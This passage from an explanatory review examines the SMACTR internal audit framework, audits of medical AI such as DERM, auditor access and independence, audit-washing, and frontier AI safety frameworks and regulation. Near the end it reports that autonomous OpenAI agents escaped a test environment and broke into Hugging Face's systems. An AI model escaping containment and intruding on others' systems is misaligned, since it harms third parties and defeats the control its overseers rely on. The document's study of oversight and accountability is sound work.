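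Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring the problem and, if it proves real, possibly excluding patients with deformed bones from the detector's intended use. The concept of intended use, borrowed from medical devices, is practical here because a hospital can narrow that use without retraining the model. They also warn that such exclusions can leave some groups with worse care.

The study offers less support for SMACTR's original purpose. The researchers had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they couldn't make the kind of comparison that Buolamwini and Gebru had made for face classifiers and that SMACTR's own examples rely on. A systematic review of the errors revealed the problem with abnormal bones, but Liu and colleagues had added that step to the Testing stage. A radiologist who read through the ten errors without any framework might have noticed the same pattern. Because the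 auditors were university researchers examining their own model, the study doesn't show what a company would do with an unwelcome finding.

### Later audits in medicine

Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, planned to test SMACTR in routine care by auditing DERM, a Skin Analytics tool that assesses skin lesions for signs of cancer. University Hospitals Birmingham, in England, was already using DERM to sort patients with suspected skin cancer. The researchers planned to interview staff about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems and how it fitted with the hospital's existing checks. They described it as the first of several such audits, but its results do not appear to have been published by December 2026.

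Other researchers have published extensively on DERM's accuracy. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, reported on 14,500 cases at two hospital trusts, one of them Birmingham. Two versions of the tool detected between 95% and 100% of melanomas among lesions with a confirmed diagnosis. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics. The UK health department commissioned NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which covered four sites. In 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reported on another 1,230 lesions from north-west England. None of these studies was a SMACTR audit. High overall sensitivity is reassuring, but the hip-fracture detector also had excellent overall results and still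 failed on half of the abnormal bones.

Radiologists know of SMACTR but don't seem to use it much. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, present SMACTR and its medical adaptation as available frameworks. They interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe in 2024 and found that the most common way of monitoring AI was to compare its past results with radiologists' reports by hand. Most of the AI projects had not reached full clinical use, and one of the biggest obstacles was a lack of resources. An audit that requires interviews, an FMEA and new labelling would need even more staff time, which these departments were already struggling to find.

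Some hospitals have adopted parts of the approach without calling it SMACTR. The radiology team in *State of the AI* (2026) builds its own algorithms, and since spring 2024 it has written a monitoring plan for each one, including an analysis of risks and hazards. The team keeps monitoring each algorithm after it enters full use. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) describes several newer alternatives for auditing clinical AI, including MACAIF, which was designed specifically to test fairness.

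## Whether a company can hold itself to account

Raji and colleagues warn that an internal audit can become "reputation management", because the auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Their remedy is for auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's, but this relies on the people whose objectivity is in doubt. The case for self-audit therefore has to rest on its other advantages. Raji and colleagues argue that insiders see more than outsiders, and sooner, and that a fixed procedure makes their findings credible. They also treat a company's own principles as an adequate standard, and they expect the findings to reach someone who will act on them.

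### What insiders can see

Employees get better access than outside auditors. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors reported lacking access to data or technical parts of the system, while no first-party auditor did. But only 12 first-party auditors took part, and they were judging their own access.

Outsiders can lack important information even when a company publishes its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) worked through a release of about 615,000 lines, tracing what users see back to the components that produce it. They found 13 points where the running system depended on something X had not released. For example, the code lowers the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, by default multiplying them by 0.75. X can override that number, so the auditors couldn't tell how much the running system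 lowers the scores. They could also see where the system used labels from X's language model, Grok, but the release didn't include the model's prompts or weights.

Some audits need much less access than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with small neural networks. They varied how much of a model's inner workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its network was. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than seeing more of the model's inner workings. Much of SMACTR's fairness testing involves estimating such gaps, so outsiders could do a good deal of it if the company let them query the product before launch.

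Access mattered most when the auditor had to detect cheating. In that experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Both experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the results could differ for a commercial model. But if the result holds, inside access is most useful when a developer is hiding something, and an auditor employed by that developer is also hardest to trust then.

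A company could give outsiders the same access as its employees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent organisations examine the most advanced AI developers using confidential information, including model internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would include systems used only inside the company, so they could start before a launch. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. They object to AI companies "checking their own homework" because of how self-checking has gone in other industries. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for AI companies and could gain work from the proposal.

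The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible.

Outside investigators still depend heavily on the company for access, as a recent case shows. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

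Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that auditors who see more technical information give better assurance but create more security risk, and that an in-house team reduces that risk. Internal auditors therefore do have an advantage, but much of it comes from companies' choices about who gets access.

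### Whether a fixed procedure makes findings credible

Raji and colleagues base their argument for a fixed audit method on two studies of tax compliance, but neither study tests such a method.

*Procedural justice and tax compliance* (Murphy, 2004) reports interviews with 29 people in and around an Australian mining town who had invested in schemes that promised tax deductions. The Tax Office later disallowed the deductions, some of them six years old, and demanded the tax with interest and penalties. Twenty-five of the investors had taken advice beforehand, usually from an accountant or solicitor. Many of the investors resisted paying because they thought the Tax Office had treated them unfairly. Murphy began with investors who were particularly vocal in the community, so the sample probably over-represented people who felt aggrieved.

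The other study, *Perception on justice, trust and tax compliance behavior in Malaysia* (Faizal, Palil et al., 2017), is based on questionnaires from 90 academics. Those who thought the tax authority treated people fairly described themselves as more compliant. The three kinds of fairness in the study together explained about 17% of the variation in compliance.

Both studies are about individuals, and neither compares a fixed audit method with a looser one. They suggest that people accept decisions more readily from an authority they consider fair. That could help an internal audit team, because engineers may cooperate more if auditors treat every product team alike. But the public has little reason to believe a finding just because engineers accept it, especially if the company never publishes the report.

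The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes "audit-washing", the use of an inadequate audit to give false assurance that a company is following norms or laws. A common form is a company auditing itself without clear standards. On this view, a bad audit can be worse than none because it makes a harmful practice look acceptable.

Hiring an outsider doesn't necessarily prevent this. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Google had to submit an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period courts had ruled against Google in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law. HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading ORCAA's report on its hiring software, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

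SMACTR's design history file would let an outsider check whether the auditors had followed the steps and what they had found, but only if the company shares it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked 43 auditors of all kinds for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to documentation and four to results, though 82% agreed in principle that auditors should publish at least some of it. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from publishing. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, so most of their audits would have been hard to compare even if they had been published.

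### Raji's later work on outside audits

Raji's later papers emphasize the role of outsiders more. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which she co-wrote, recommends laws that require independent audits against clearly defined standards and make companies disclose the main findings for peer review. It also recommends that companies tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and that audits involve the people most at risk. Its other recommendations are a standard system for reporting harm and a formal way to evaluate auditors, perhaps including accreditation, although that was among the least popular options in the paper's survey.

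In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues consider who should choose and pay the auditor. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the audited firm did. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Both studies concern outside auditors, but the same pressures should be stronger on internal auditors, because the company employs them and they may work alongside the same product teams for years.

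Familiarity also has benefits, because auditors need time to understand a complicated business. Raji, Xu and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether forcing companies to rotate auditors improves audits. They are more confident about changing how auditors are chosen and paid, and suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor or that a central fund pay the fees. An oversight board would set the rules and discipline auditors who broke them. The US created a similar board for financial auditors after Arthur Andersen failed to stop Enron, which paid it for both auditing and consulting, from overstating its profits.

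This is consistent with the 2020 paper, which presented internal audits as a complement to external ones. But Raji, Xu and colleagues also warn that an external audit may work no better than an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope. A company could therefore gain very little independence by replacing its internal audit with an external one.

### Whether a company's own principles are enough

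The German Marshall Fund distinguishes an audit from an "assessment", which is less rigorous because it compares a firm with its own goals instead of a third party's standards. SMACTR would be an assessment by this definition, as was the review that gave Google's privacy programme a perfect result.

A company can drop part of the standard, as Google did in 2025 when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. It can also keep a commitment but make it too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the documents in which twelve AI companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one of its thresholds at AI substantially accelerating AI research, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but compared it only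 with historical rates, so an auditor who could have tried to measure a doubling would now have to guess what "substantially" means.

Over the same period, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework, so an auditor can't fault the company for not doing something it only said it might do.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their commitments, as they learn more about the risks and which measures work. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Outsiders could then judge the change. But an internal auditor would still have to apply the new text, and could approve a decision that the old text ruled out.

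The law provides a standard that companies can't rewrite. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a narrower one, such as whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act. But legal standards have gaps too. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that the chief science officer of pymetrics, when asked about transgender and intersex people, said the law didn't require clients to assess effects on very small groups. A company's principle of fairness could cover those groups, which is a reason to audit against both the principle and the law.

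California has made some voluntary commitments enforceable. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives internal auditors a stronger argument when they find a breach, but it could also encourage companies to promise less.

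### Who acts on the findings

Auditors of every kind struggle to get companies to act. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company didn't make. Of 43 auditors, 28 said companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 23 said they could not require changes before deployment, a power that SMACTR doesn't give its auditors either.

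Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told the researchers that lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability" about harm. An internal audit lead at a social media company said that the risk and compliance department was the safest place for an audit team, but that product teams hated working with that department. An audit team that wants the engineers' cooperation may have to give up some of its protection.

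Internal reviews can still change a company's decisions. In 2018, the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that it discriminated against women. Companies rarely publish internal findings, so such cases may be more common than they appear, but outsiders also can't count the times a company ignored its auditors.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the SMACTR paper, later left Google in disputes over their work there. Gebru left in December 2020 after a disagreement about a paper on the risks of large language models. She said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her offer to resign if it did not meet certain conditions. Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential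 files out of the company.

Raji, Xu and colleagues cite Google as an example of a conflict of interest. They write that it dismissed two researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of language models that later proved essential to its product plans. They don't give Google's account, and Raji had written papers with both researchers. Neither dispute was about a SMACTR audit, so the disputes don't show how Google handled audit findings. But they illustrate how vulnerable an internal critic is, since the company controls her job and what she can publish about its products.

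Outside auditors can criticise a company without losing their jobs, but the company may still ignore them. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from a team led by a former American Civil Liberties Union official. The final report, in 2020, was scathing and called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund points out that the auditors had no way to enforce their recommendations.

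Outsiders can use publicity to put pressure on companies. Raji, Xu and colleagues credit outside investigations with successful lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums and the withdrawal or redesign of products. In the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. An internal audit can't create that pressure if its findings stay inside the company, so it needs support from someone senior. In established internal auditing, the audit team reports directly to the board rather than to the managers it audits. SMACTR's auditors present their findings to "leadership and product teams", which may include the executive who wants to launch the product.

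### What companies and regulators now require

Few leading AI companies have publicly committed to internal audits of how they manage catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, including internal and external audit. The table gives the scores for eight of the companies. The other four (Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver) scored 0% for internal audit.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
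|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. The frameworks concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so a company could score 0% and still have a team checking its products for bias. Among the high scorers, Microsoft mentions independent internal audit, but it's unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures. Anthropic explicitly limits its outside compliance reviews to procedure. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

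Some frameworks specify who can overrule a launch decision. OpenAI's leadership can act without the company's internal safety advisory group, but a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. Most of the twelve companies had no comparable arrangement, and nine scored 10% or less for board-level oversight of risk.

Gomez and colleagues describe how such companies could build an internal audit function. They favour a mixed team, with an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists and control how much sensitive information each one sees. The team would report to the board. It could audit the models, the security and monitoring systems around them, or the company's governance, including its rules for approving releases and overriding objections.

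The governance audits would complement SMACTR, which concentrates on individual products. Gomez and colleagues also expect them to be cheaper and to stay valid longer, because a company's decision-making structure changes less often than its models. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits.

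The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, moves in this direction. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must make someone responsible for checking whether their management of systemic risks is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose employees or outsiders to do the checking, so it could meet the requirement by using an internal audit team that reports to the board.

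California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities, but it defines them narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not meet that definition, so the law did not require OpenAI to report it.
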